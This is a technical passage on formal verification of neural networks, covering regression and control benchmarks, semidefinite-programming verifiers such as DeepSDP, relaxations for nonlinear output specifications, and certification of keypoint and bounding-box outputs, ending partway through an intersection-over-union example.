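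Many of the benchmarks do not involve classification:

| Benchmark | What the network computes | Property | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL CNN | Remaining life of an aircraft component | Stability, monotonicity, output range under given conditions | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| NN4Sys | Database positions, query sizes, video bitrates | Limited error, monotonicity | 33,000 to 37 million |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | Predicted distance close to the requested one | 500,000 to 68 million |
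| LinearizeNN | Command for a taxiing aircraft | Command within a band around a linear model | 203,000 |
| ml4acopf | Operating point of a power grid | Limited violation of grid constraints | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Control of a model quadrotor | Stability | 275 |
| cersyve | Safety certificate for a control task | Certificate valid over the whole state space | 1,000 to 4,000 |

Another benchmark covers object detection with a reduced YOLO network. Its property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence under every permitted perturbation.

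Tools that handle classifiers well also handle these tasks. Seven of them settled all 62 problems about the remaining life of a component, and two settled 20 of the 21 cGAN problems. However, the cGAN networks have only five inputs, and the stability properties for component life allow only 2 to 16 sensor values to vary. These results show that a numerical output does not by itself prevent verification, but they do not show that tools can verify a large regression network when its whole input can vary.

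Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty for the same reason. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their problems allow every pixel to change by up to 1/255.

Verifying ordinary image networks can take a lot of computation even when the perturbation sets are much smaller than most applications would need. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six convolutional classifiers trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on about 5 per cent of the problems overall and on 14 per cent for the hardest network. In the competition, the same tool settled 38 of 60 problems from a selection weighted towards difficult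 ones, more than any other entry.

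## Bounding the output with quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

The triangle relaxation cannot prove f(x) ≤ 2.5 for the example network without branching, because it encloses each ReLU separately and only with straight lines. Quadratic inequalities can describe a ReLU exactly and can also contain products of two neurons' values. DeepSDP, a verifier by Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces the network's activation functions with quadratic inequalities that their true inputs and outputs always satisfy. A solver then searches for a weighted sum of the inequalities that implies the specification. This search is a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimises a linear function of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalue.

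The approach comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour is only partly known. When engineers cannot model a component exactly, they write quadratic constraints that its behaviour must satisfy, then prove a property of every behaviour that satisfies them.

### Constraints for the input set

A single input x lies between l and u exactly when

(x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, or −x² + (l + u)x − lu ≥ 0.

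We can write any quadratic expression in x as vᵀPv, where v = (x, 1) and P is a symmetric matrix. The 1 in v lets this form include linear and constant terms. Here the rows of P are (−1, (l + u)/2) and ((l + u)/2, −lu).

A box with n coordinates has n such inequalities. Multiplying each by a weight of zero or more and adding the results gives another quadratic expression that is never negative on the box. In DeepSDP, the solver chooses these weights, called multipliers, because different specifications need different combinations. Multiplying the limits of different coordinates together brings the total to 2n² − n inequalities, but the extra inequalities did not tighten the bounds in the team's computations.

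Quadratic constraints can describe other sets in the same way. For a polytope with the inequalities aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ, the product of any two differences aᵢᵀx − bᵢ is at least zero inside the set, since neither factor is positive. A point that violates every inequality also satisfies all these constraints, but the description is exact if no such point exists. It needs up to one multiplier per pair of inequalities.

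### Constraints for the activation functions

Let z be the value that enters a neuron and y = φ(z) its output. Fazlyab and colleagues use several general properties of activation functions:

- **Sector.** If the graph of φ lies between the lines αz and βz, then (y − αz)(y − βz) ≤ 0. ReLU and tanh lie in the sector from 0 to 1.
- **Slope.** If every chord of the graph has a slope between α and β, then any two points on it satisfy the same kind of inequality, with the differences in y and z in place of y and z. The sigmoid function equals ½ at z = 0, so it lies in no such sector, but its slope is between 0 and 1.
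- **Boundedness.** If y stays between two limits, the inequality for an interval applies to it. For tanh this is 1 − y² ≥ 0.

A sector alone is a loose description. At z = 1 the sector from 0 to 1 allows any output between 0 and 1, but a ReLU outputs exactly 1. The ReLU always lies on the edge of its sector, so the inequality becomes an equation, and two linear constraints select the correct edge:

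y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. In this exact description, the equation's multiplier can have either sign, but the inequalities' multipliers must be nonnegative.

Pre-activation bounds tighten these constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues use interval propagation before running the solver to find the stable ReLUs, which satisfy a linear equation. For tanh, bounds on z narrow the sector. If z stays between −2 and 2, the lower slope rises from 0 to tanh(2)/2, about 0.48. Intersecting several sectors that touch the curve at different points gives a closer fit.

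For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation bounds l and u, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, a tutorial from 2021, bring in the top edge of the triangle, c(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l). They use the three constraints

y(y − z) = 0, y(y − c(z)) ≤ 0, (y − z)(y − c(z)) ≤ 0.

Together these describe the ReLU exactly and confine z to its bounds.

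The slope property also links different neurons. Two neurons with the same activation function give two points on one curve, so for ReLUs

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≤ 0.

For instance, if one neuron's input exceeds another's by 3, its output exceeds the other's by 0 to 3. This holds even when the two neurons are in different layers, so the constraint can relate parts of the network that no single weight matrix connects. Fazlyab and colleagues call these constraints repeated nonlinearities. The same property underlies LipSDP, a related program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant.

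### The S-procedure and the matrix inequality

The specification also becomes a matrix, S. To prove cᵀf(x) ≤ h, for example, S represents 2(cᵀf(x) − h), which must be zero or less. S acts on the input and the output together, so it can express f(x) ≥ 2·x1 or the pendulum's energy law. S represents the squared terms in the energy directly, without the chords and tangents that a linear relaxation needs.

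Next, put every quantity in one long vector v, which contains the network's input, the outputs of all its hidden neurons and a final 1. Each pre-activation value z = Wy + b is linear in v, so each constraint on an activation is quadratic in v. Let P stand for the weighted input constraints and Q for the weighted activation constraints, arranged so that both expressions are at least zero on every true run of the network. M_in(P), M_mid(Q) and M_out(S) are the same three matrices rewritten to act on v. DeepSDP asks for multipliers such that

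M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

The notation M ⪯ 0 means that vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently that M has no positive eigenvalue. Negating M gives the usual SDP condition that a matrix has no negative eigenvalue.

Suppose a solver finds such multipliers. Take any input in the set X, run the network on it, and let v be the resulting vector. Then:

1. vᵀM_in(P)v ≥ 0, because the input lies in X.
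2. vᵀM_mid(Q)v ≥ 0, because the activations are genuine.
3. The sum of all three expressions is at most 0, by the matrix inequality.
4. Therefore vᵀM_out(S)v ≤ 0, which is the specification.

This argument, called the S-procedure, turns a statement about every input in X into a search for a finite list of numbers. Anyone can check the resulting proof by computing the eigenvalues of one matrix. If the specification consists of several inequalities, each needs its own S and may have its own multipliers.

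The converse does not hold in general, so DeepSDP is sound but incomplete. The matrix inequality covers every vector v, including vectors that no run of the network could produce, and a specification that is true of the network may fail on some of them.

### The example network by hand

Take the example network again, f(x) = y1 + y2, with z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and both inputs between −1 and 1. The ReLU equations are y1² = y1·z1 and y2² = y2·z2. Let s = y1 + y2, which is the output, and d = y1 − y2. Adding the two equations gives

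y1² + y2² = x1·s + x2·d.

The left-hand side is also (s² + d²)/2. Multiplying by 2 and completing the squares leads to

(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So for any fixed input, the point (s, d) lies on a circle around (x1, x2) with a radius of at most √2. The output is therefore at most x1 + √2, and

f(x) ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

This proves f(x) ≤ 2.5 without any branching. The linear program gave only 3.

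The same proof in the form of the S-procedure is a single identity. With coefficients rounded to three places, the weighted input constraints are

p = 0.854(1 − x1²) + 0.354(1 − x2²),

and the weighted ReLU equations are

q = 0.707[y1(z1 − y1) + y2(z2 − y2)].

Expanding everything shows that

f − (1 + √2) + p + q = −[0.5(1 − x1)² + 0.354(s − x1 − √2)² + 0.354(d − x2)²].

The right-hand side is minus a sum of squares, so it is never positive for any x1, x2, y1 and y2. When the values come from an actual run of the network, p is at least 0 and q equals 0, so f ≤ 1 + √2. A solver would return the four coefficients in p and q, because the two ReLU equations could have different multipliers.

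The other test property, f(x) ≥ 2·x1, needs only the constraints y ≥ z. Giving each constraint a multiplier of 1 makes the weighted sum zero, which is enough to prove the property.

### Why the bound is not exact

The true maximum is 2, so the relaxation still leaves a gap of 0.414. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) describes DeepSDP as the dual of another problem, which makes the source of the gap easier to see. In that problem, the unknown is a matrix that contains the product of every pair of entries in v. A matrix that comes from a single vector has rank one, and the constraints hold exactly. The relaxation drops the rank condition, so it also accepts matrices obtained by averaging over several vectors, and the constraints only have to hold on average.

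For the example network, the bound of 2.414 comes from an equal mixture of two false runs, both with x1 = 1:

| x2 | z1 | y1 | y1(y1 − z1) | z2 | y2 | y2(y2 − z2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.707 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.707 | −0.5 |

Real neurons would output 2 and 0 in the first row. Neither row satisfies the ReLU equations, but each neuron's errors cancel across the two rows. The constraint that couples the two neurons also holds on average, so adding it does not lower the bound.

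*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* gives a convex formulation of ReLU verification with no gap. A completely positive program permits only averages over vectors whose entries are all nonnegative. If y and y − z are both entries of these vectors, their product is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero in every vector. This rules out the table above, where y1 − z1 is −0.293 in the first row. The program is hard to solve because deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The paper uses the exact formulation to compare existing semidefinite relaxations and find the sources of their large gaps.

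Azuma and colleagues prove that the ordinary relaxation is exact for a single ReLU whose input ranges over an interval, if the interval's centre plus the neuron's bias is at least zero. The result extends to a layer of neurons over a box when the weight matrix is diagonal, so each neuron depends on only one input.

The condition on the centre matters because, without it, a semidefinite relaxation that leaves out bounds on the neurons' outputs can be looser than a linear one. Suppose that z ranges from −9 to 1, with no bias, and we want the maximum of y = relu(z), which is 1. The triangle relaxation gives this value exactly, since y ≤ (z + 9)/10 ≤ 1. With only the interval constraint and the three basic ReLU constraints, the semidefinite program gives 25/16, about 1.56. Adding the bound y(1 − y) ≥ 0, which follows from interval propagation, restores the exact value.

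Azuma and colleagues also state that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer when the input set is a ball, but a small example contradicts this. Let w1, w2 and w3 be unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, and consider

g(x) = |w1ᵀx| + |w2ᵀx| + |w3ᵀx|.

Since |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t), this is a network with six ReLUs, and its maximum over the unit disc is 2. In an equal mixture of the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each t = wᵢᵀx has a mean of 0 and a mean square of ½. If the two ReLUs for t output (1/√2 + t)/2 and (1/√2 − t)/2, they satisfy their constraints on average and add up to 1/√2. The relaxation therefore allows a total of 3/√2, about 2.12, which exceeds the true maximum even though the network is shallow and the input set is simple.

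### Finding the tightest half-space or ellipsoid

So far S has been fixed, and the answer is either a proof or "unknown". If part of S is variable, a solver can use the same matrix inequality to find the best bound. In the constraint cᵀf(x) ≤ h, the bound h enters S linearly, so the solver can minimise h while choosing the multipliers. This gives the tightest half-space in the direction c that DeepSDP can certify. Repeating this for several directions encloses the reachable set in a polytope. A regression output with a tolerance needs only two directions, one for the upper bound and one for the lower.

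When a network has several related outputs, an ellipsoid may fit them better than a box. The ellipsoid is the set of outputs y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, and the aim is to minimise its volume, which is proportional to the determinant of A⁻¹. The matrix S now contains products of the unknowns A and b, so the problem is not convex in this form. The Schur complement, a standard tool, replaces these products with a larger matrix in which the unknowns appear only linearly.

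Ellipsoids are also useful when the input is random. A normally distributed input can be arbitrarily large, so it cannot satisfy a specification with certainty. But if an ellipsoid contains the input with probability at least p, and the network maps the whole ellipsoid into an acceptable set, the output is acceptable with probability at least p. In their tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues use this to turn a worst-case verifier into a probabilistic one.

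S can also describe the next state of a system that a neural network controls. The DeepSDP paper uses this to check a network that replaces a predictive controller.

### How tight DeepSDP is on random networks

To measure tightness, Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 random ReLU networks for each depth from one to five hidden layers. Each network had ten inputs and one output, and each input could vary by 0.2 around 1. They compared DeepSDP's upper bounds on the output with those from an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues and a linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter. A mixed-integer solver gave the exact maximum. The table shows the average bounds and times, in seconds, on a personal computer with 8 GB of memory.

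| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 1.07 | 2.04 | – | – | – |
| DeepSDP bound | 1.12 | 2.52 | 11.08 | 47.74 | 218.8 |
| Earlier SDP bound | 1.13 | 2.74 | 12.21 | 54.15 | 266.3 |
| LP bound | 1.81 | 7.62 | 50.60 | 368.65 | 3004.9 |
| Exact, time | 0.04 | 25.96 | – | – | – |
| DeepSDP, time | 0.82 | 8.26 | 34.18 | 78.95 | 164.63 |
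| Earlier SDP, time | 0.55 | 4.71 | 31.20 | 94.74 | 207.77 |

With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's average bound is 24 per cent above the exact average, the earlier relaxation's is 34 per cent above, and the linear bound is 3.7 times the exact average. With five layers, the linear bound is almost 14 times DeepSDP's, but there is no exact value at that depth, so we can't tell from the table how loose either bound is.

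The earlier relaxation uses the same three ReLU constraints and bounds on each activation. DeepSDP adds coupling between neurons, which the team credits for the method's advantage in deep networks. In a separate test on random networks with ten neurons per layer, coupling tightened the enclosing polytope most in the deeper networks. Coupling neurons within a single layer made no visible difference in any of the team's experiments.

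These results come from small networks with random weights. Training changes the weights in ways that could help or hurt a relaxation, and none of the 500 networks performed a task. The exact solver was also about 20 times faster than DeepSDP on one hidden layer, so there is little reason to use a relaxation there. The linear method took negligible time, so its results are a poor guide to what linear bounds can achieve with more computation. Azuma and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSDP was less accurate than other verification methods.

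### The cost and how sparsity reduces it

The main matrix has one row for each input, one for each hidden neuron and one for the constant. Without coupling, the number of multipliers is proportional to the number of neurons, n. Coupling every pair adds n(n − 1)/2 more, or about 500,000 for a network with 1,000 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most of these couplings do not tighten the bound, but they could not tell in advance which ones would.

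The matrix condition is the larger obstacle. General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a large system of equations at each step. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives the running time of these methods as order n⁶ and their memory use as order n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. A network with 10,000 neurons, which is small for an image classifier, would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

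The layered structure of a network can help reduce this. The equation y(y − Wy′ − b) = 0 multiplies a neuron's output y only by itself, by the outputs y′ of the previous layer and by constants. If we leave out the coupling and use a linear specification, the main matrix has non-zero blocks only for pairs of adjacent layers and for the constant.

This pattern is an example of chordal sparsity. The matrix's graph has a node for each row and an edge between two nodes if the entry they share can be non-zero. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the loop. In that case, by a standard theorem, the matrix meets the semidefinite condition exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that each meet it, with one small matrix for each fully connected group of nodes.

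In a network with 10 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full matrix has 1,011 rows. The theorem replaces it with nine matrices with 201 rows each and one with 111. The two conditions are equivalent, so the bound stays the same, but the solver handles much smaller matrices.

Coupling constraints reduce the sparsity that this saving depends on. Coupling a neuron in layer 1 to one in layer 9 puts a non-zero entry far from the chain, and coupling every pair fills the whole matrix. Restricting the coupling to adjacent layers preserves most of the pattern but may loosen the bound in deep networks, where coupling helped most. A specification that multiplies inputs by outputs also breaks the chain, since it connects the first layer to the last. Fazlyab and colleagues left the use of such sparsity to future work.

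### A first-order method for larger networks

Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing the matrix. They target networks that were not trained for verification. Linear relaxations tend to work poorly on such networks, and retraining is often impractical. Their method uses gradients to solve a formulation that they show is equivalent to the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues.

The method relies on the fact that any multipliers of the right sign give a valid upper bound, even if they are far from the best ones. Rescale every activation to lie between −1 and 1. For fixed multipliers, the specification plus the weighted constraints is then a quadratic function of the activations, which we can write as

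c + ½·vᵀMv,

where v contains the constant 1 and the N activations, c is a number and M is a symmetric matrix. Choose a non-negative number κᵢ for each entry of v. If the diagonal matrix with entries κᵢ minus M has no negative eigenvalue, then vᵀMv is at most the sum of the κᵢvᵢ². No vᵢ² exceeds 1, so the specification function is at most

c + ½·(κ₀ + κ₁ + … + κ_N).

If the smallest eigenvalue is −t, with t > 0, adding t to every κᵢ satisfies the semidefinite condition and raises the bound by t(N + 1)/2. The condition can therefore be replaced by a penalty in the function to minimise, leaving only the constraints that the κᵢ and the multipliers are non-negative.

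Each step to reduce the bound needs the eigenvector for the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm approximates this eigenvector using only matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of activations, and the calculation runs on graphics processors. The final certificate uses a full eigenvalue calculation instead of the approximation, which takes 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step. The extra accuracy matters because, with 10,000 activations, an error of 0.001 in the eigenvalue shifts the bound by 5.

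The team tested the method on image classifiers, with perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images that each network classifies correctly, the percentage it still classifies correctly under a gradient attack, and the percentage that each relaxation can certify.

| Network | ε | Correct | Under attack | Certified, first-order SDP | Certified, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
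| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on attacked images | 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained on attacked images | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

On the MNIST convolutional network, the linear program certifies almost nothing, while the semidefinite relaxation's certified accuracy is within about 7 percentage points of the accuracy under attack. Better pre-activation bounds account for part of the gain. For the second network in the table, Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 82 per cent with an interior-point solver, and the first-order method reached 91 per cent. But on a small sample of identical problems, the first-order method's bounds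 were slightly worse than the interior-point solver's, so the optimiser does not explain the improvement. Dathathri and colleagues attribute it to computing the pre-activation bounds with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic.

Solving one problem still takes up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to 3 hours for a convolutional one, on a single graphics processor. The bounds also loosen as networks grow. The gap between the attack and the certificate is 13 points for the smaller CIFAR-10 network (about 10,000 activations and 200,000 parameters) and 31 points for the larger one (about 20,000 activations and 2 million parameters). The team saw the gap widen further in preliminary tests on bigger networks. The comparison also predates α,β-CROWN, and none of the top five tools in the 2026 competition uses semidefinite programming as its main approach.

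Dathathri and colleagues also verified a specification with no class label, for a network that generates images. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. The property limits the squared reconstruction error:

‖s − D(z)‖² ≤ τ for every code z near the code of the image s,

where D is the decoder. They set τ to 40.97, the median squared distance between an MNIST digit and the closest digit with a different label. A linear method has to replace the square with something linear, for example by bounding each pixel's error separately and adding the squares of those bounds. The semidefinite relaxation takes the quadratic function as it is.

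The decoder had about 10,000 activations, and the test used 100 images. For changes to the code of up to 0.1 standard deviations, the certified percentage was close to the percentage that survived a gradient attack, so a tighter method could have certified few additional images. The semidefinite method certified half of the images for changes of up to about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for interval propagation. Interval propagation is the weakest baseline available, and the team did not compare its method with bound propagation or branching on this task.

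## Certifying predictions, physical models and vision outputs

When a network predicts a pendulum's next state or draws a box around a runway, the user usually cares about a function of its outputs, such as the energy or the overlap of two boxes. The tightness of a certificate therefore depends on the relaxations of both the network and this function.

### Relaxing the output function

Qin and colleagues call a specification convex-relaxable if, given bounds on the input x and the output y, an efficient procedure can find a convex set containing every triple (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y). The verifier then maximises z over this set, subject to the triangle relaxations of the neurons.

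Their first output function is the expected cost of a classifier's mistakes. Requiring this cost to be at most ε and multiplying through by the softmax denominator gives Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)·(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0, where yⱼ is the score of label j and dⱼ is its cost. The relaxation replaces each exponential with a variable that lies below the chord of the curve and above its tangents. In the worst case, the variables for labels that cost more than ε lie on the chord and the others lie on the tangents. The relaxation becomes looser as the range of possible scores widens. If a score varies by 1, the chord at the midpoint is 13 per cent above the true exponential. If it varies by 4, the chord there is nearly four times the true value.

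The expected error of a digit sum contains products of probabilities from different images, and a product is harder to enclose than an exponential. The standard relaxation is the McCormick envelope, which Qin and colleagues use for their quadratic specifications. If p lies in [l₁, u₁] and q in [l₂, u₂], then (p − l₁)(q − l₂) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

pq ≥ l₂p + l₁q − l₁l₂.

The other pairs of limits give three more linear inequalities. The largest error is (u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂)/4, so tripling both ranges multiplies it by nine. For example, if p and q both lie between 0.6 and 1, then at p = q = 0.8 the envelope allows any product from 0.60 to 0.68, although the true value is 0.64. An error of 0.04 is small, but the sum of two digits involves 100 products, and the relaxation allows many of them to err in the harmful direction at once. With four digits there are 10,000 products of four factors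 each.

For the pendulum's energy, the relaxation introduces a matrix whose entries represent the pairwise products of the inputs and outputs, including squares. Each entry satisfies the McCormick inequalities, each square also lies below its chord, and the matrix satisfies a semidefinite condition. DeepSDP uses a similar condition, but its matrix has a row for every hidden neuron. Here the hidden neurons are still bounded by the triangle relaxation, so the pendulum's matrix needs only seven rows: three for inputs, three for outputs and one for a constant.

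Qin and colleagues verified 0.9 percentage points more of the test examples at small radii, and 4.8 more at larger ones, when they added the semidefinite condition. In theory, the condition should make no difference here, because the energy contains squares but no products of different variables. We can take any solution found without the condition and set each off-diagonal entry of the matrix to the product of its two variables, which satisfies the condition without changing the objective value. The reported difference may come from the solvers.

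### How tight the nonlinear certificates were

To measure tightness, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test examples they could verify with the share for which a gradient search, restarted 20 times from random points, found no violation. The share that actually satisfies the specification lies between the two. For the pendulum, which has only three state variables, they checked a grid of 239,000 points instead. Every input set was an ℓ∞ box around a test example.

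| Specification | Network | Radius | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected semantic cost at most 0.23, CIFAR-10 | 7 layers, 860,000 parameters | Up to 6/255 | Under 0.9 |
| Expected error of a two-digit sum at most 1 | 2 layers, 15,880 parameters | 2/255 | Under 1.5 |
| Same | Same | 6/255 | About 13 |
| Pendulum's energy does not rise | 2 layers, 120 parameters | 0.02 | 3.98 (70.00 verified, 73.98 by grid search) |
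| Same | Same | 0.06 | 22.05 |

The CIFAR-10 result is tight, but the specification is lenient because it limits only the expected cost, and the correct label has a cost of zero. The costs come from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They are at most 0.22 for confusing two vehicles or two animals, and at least 0.26 for confusing a vehicle with an animal. The threshold of 0.23 lies between these ranges, but a network could give an aeroplane an 80 per cent probability of being a horse and a 20 per cent probability of being an aeroplane and still pass, with an expected cost of 0.224.

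Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of softmax probabilities cause the larger gap for digit sums, and their other results fit this explanation. At 2/255, the gap was 4.2 points for two digits, 14.1 for three and 26.1 for four. These figures come from an appendix, which also gives a gap of 19.9 points for two digits at 6/255. Both two-digit gaps are larger than those in the main text, and the paper doesn't explain why. Another specification required a digit classifier to keep some uncertainty in its predictions, measured by entropy. Its relaxation also involves products of variables, and the gap was 19.9 points at 2/255 and almost 44 at 6/255.

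For the pendulum, a radius of 0.02 corresponds to about 1 centimetre in each coordinate and 0.2 radians per second in angular velocity. The grid search can miss a violation between grid points, so 73.98 per cent is an upper estimate of the true share. The relaxation ran about ten times faster than the grid search, and the gap would widen with more state variables because the number of grid points grows exponentially. For the largest image classifier, the linear program took between 3 and 10 seconds per image.

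### Comparing two models by what can be verified

Qin and colleagues also tested whether verification reveals differences that ordinary test scores don't show. For each task they trained two networks, A and B, with similar accuracy, but put more weight on satisfying the specification when training A.

The pendulum networks predict the state 0.1 seconds ahead. Network B had the smaller average error on the test set, 0.054 against 0.072 for network A. But at a radius of 0.06, the energy law could be verified for 64.16 per cent of test states with A and 34.53 per cent with B. When each network was run for 200 steps with its predictions fed back as inputs, A followed the simulated pendulum closely and came to rest, while the pendulum predicted by B kept swinging. An error that adds a little energy at each step can have little effect on a one-step test but make a long prediction badly wrong.

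On CIFAR-10, the semantic specification was verifiable for 93.5 per cent of images with A and 84.3 per cent with B. A also had fewer semantically distant labels in plots of the predicted labels between three vehicle images.

These comparisons are suggestive, but each involves only one pair of networks. A's training penalised energy errors, which could explain both its certificates and its better long-run prediction. Simply measuring energy violations on the test set might have separated the two pendulum networks just as well. The numbers are also inconsistent. Adding the 22.05-point gap to A's 64.16 per cent gives a true share of about 86 per cent at a radius of 0.06, but the grid search found only 73.98 per cent at 0.02. A larger radius cannot raise the true share, so the figures probably come from different models or test states.

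### Regression

A tolerance on a single number is linear in the output, so it needs no further relaxation, and any looseness in the bounds comes from the network. In the simplest case, the user wants the output interval itself. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies interval bound propagation to regression networks that stand in for models of physical systems, to find how uncertainty in the inputs affects the prediction.

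The regression benchmarks in the verifier competition include three convolutional networks from Collins Aerospace, described by Ladner and colleagues, that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a time series of sensor readings. The stability properties allow selected readings to change by 5 to 40 per cent, and the monotonicity properties shift readings by 5 to 20 per cent. Seven tools settled every problem, so certifying a regression output is routine for networks of this size (up to 262,000 parameters) when only a few sensors are uncertain.

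Some benchmarks simplify the original task. A learned index is a network that predicts where a record sits in a database, and a bound on its error limits how far the database has to search. The original design uses a tree of networks, in which one network's prediction selects the next. Most verifiers can't handle this selection step, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. A certificate for that network doesn't apply to the tree.

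The power-grid benchmark checks power balance and the limits on lines, generators and voltage. Its designers adjusted the size of the perturbation and the permitted violation until a simple gradient search no longer found counterexamples. A proof therefore shows that the violation stays below a threshold chosen to make a useful test problem, and this threshold may differ from what a grid operator would accept.

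In the cGAN benchmark, a generator network turns a distance and four random numbers into a picture of a vehicle, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs, so the input set is defined over those five numbers rather than over pixel values. A proof can therefore cover realistic changes that no small box of pixel values could describe, but it applies only to images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real camera image.

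### Keypoints and pose

Pose estimation finds an object's position and orientation relative to a camera. A common method uses a neural network to locate keypoints, which are fixed landmarks on the object, and then computes the pose that best matches them. The user's error tolerance applies to the pose, but the network outputs keypoints.

In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo and colleagues (2024) convert the pose tolerance into a separate error limit for each keypoint, make these limits as generous as possible, and treat checking each limit as a classification problem. Separate limits are stricter than necessary because they don't account for errors that offset each other. Suppose the pose stays within tolerance whenever two keypoints' horizontal errors satisfy |δ₁ + δ₂| ≤ 2 pixels. The largest equal limits that guarantee this are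 |δ₁| ≤ 1 and |δ₂| ≤ 1. Errors of +2 and −2 break both limits, even though they sum to zero and leave the pose within tolerance.

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) keep the joint condition and write it as a polytope of permitted errors. Their network produces one heatmap per keypoint, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the keypoint's position. That position jumps from pixel to pixel as the scores change, so a chord or tangent is no use. Instead, they enclose all reachable heatmaps in a zonotope and use a mixed-integer solver to search it for heatmaps whose maxima violate the joint condition. The network is certified if none exist, but the result is unknown if the solver finds some, because the zonotope also contains heatmaps that the network cannot produce.

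The search needs a yes-or-no variable for each pixel of each heatmap, about 94,000 in all. But a pixel cannot hold the maximum if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some permitted pixel. Removing the variables for such pixels leaves about 50 on average when the disturbance lies outside the object, and roughly 800 to 2,000 when it covers part of the object.

Luo and Liu tested a network with 657,000 parameters that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft in 64-by-64-pixel images. The full tolerance was 10° for each rotation and 4, 4 and 20 metres for the three directions of translation. They disturbed the images by pasting in people and vehicles. The input set contained every weighted average of an original image and up to four altered copies. The table gives the percentage of images that passed 100 random tests and the percentages certified with the joint condition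 and with separate limits.

| Tolerance | One copy, object beside the aircraft: tests / joint / separate | Three copies, objects overlapping the aircraft: tests / joint / separate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 / 99.5 / 47.5 | 100 / 64.3 / 33.1 |
| Half | 100 / 99.0 / 0 | 100 / 64.3 / 0 |
| One fifth | 100 / 71.6 / 0 | 96.0 / 30.4 / 0 |
| One tenth | 88.7 / 10.3 / 0 | 73.9 / 1.4 / 0 |

When the tolerance is halved, only the joint condition gives a useful certificate. At one tenth, which is 1° of rotation, even the joint method certifies little. Luo and Liu attribute the remaining gap to the zonotope. Part of it may also come from the tests, since 100 random images are less likely to expose a failure than a gradient search. The joint method averaged between 9 and 250 seconds per image, depending on the disturbance and the tolerance.

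Weighted averages of images are a limited model of people moving around an aircraft, because they include half-transparent people at the chosen positions but not a solid person standing between two of them. The certificate also covers only the keypoints. Luo and Liu derive the polytope from a linear approximation of the pose calculation, so proving that the keypoints stay inside it does not quite prove that the pose stays within 10°.

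### The overlap of two boxes

An object detector outputs the edges of a box. The usual measure of its accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = I/(A + P − I),

where A is the area of the true box, P the area of the predicted box and I the area of their intersection. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and bound propagation shows that each predicted edge is within 1 of its true position. The left and bottom edges then lie in [−1, 1], and the right and top edges in [9, 11]. We want to prove that the IoU is at least 0.5.

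The obvious method applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the formula. The predicted box measures between 8 and 12 on each side, so P lies in [64, 144], and I lies in [64, 100]. The denominator is then at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. This gives a lower bound on the IoU of 64/180, or 0.356, which is too low to prove the property.

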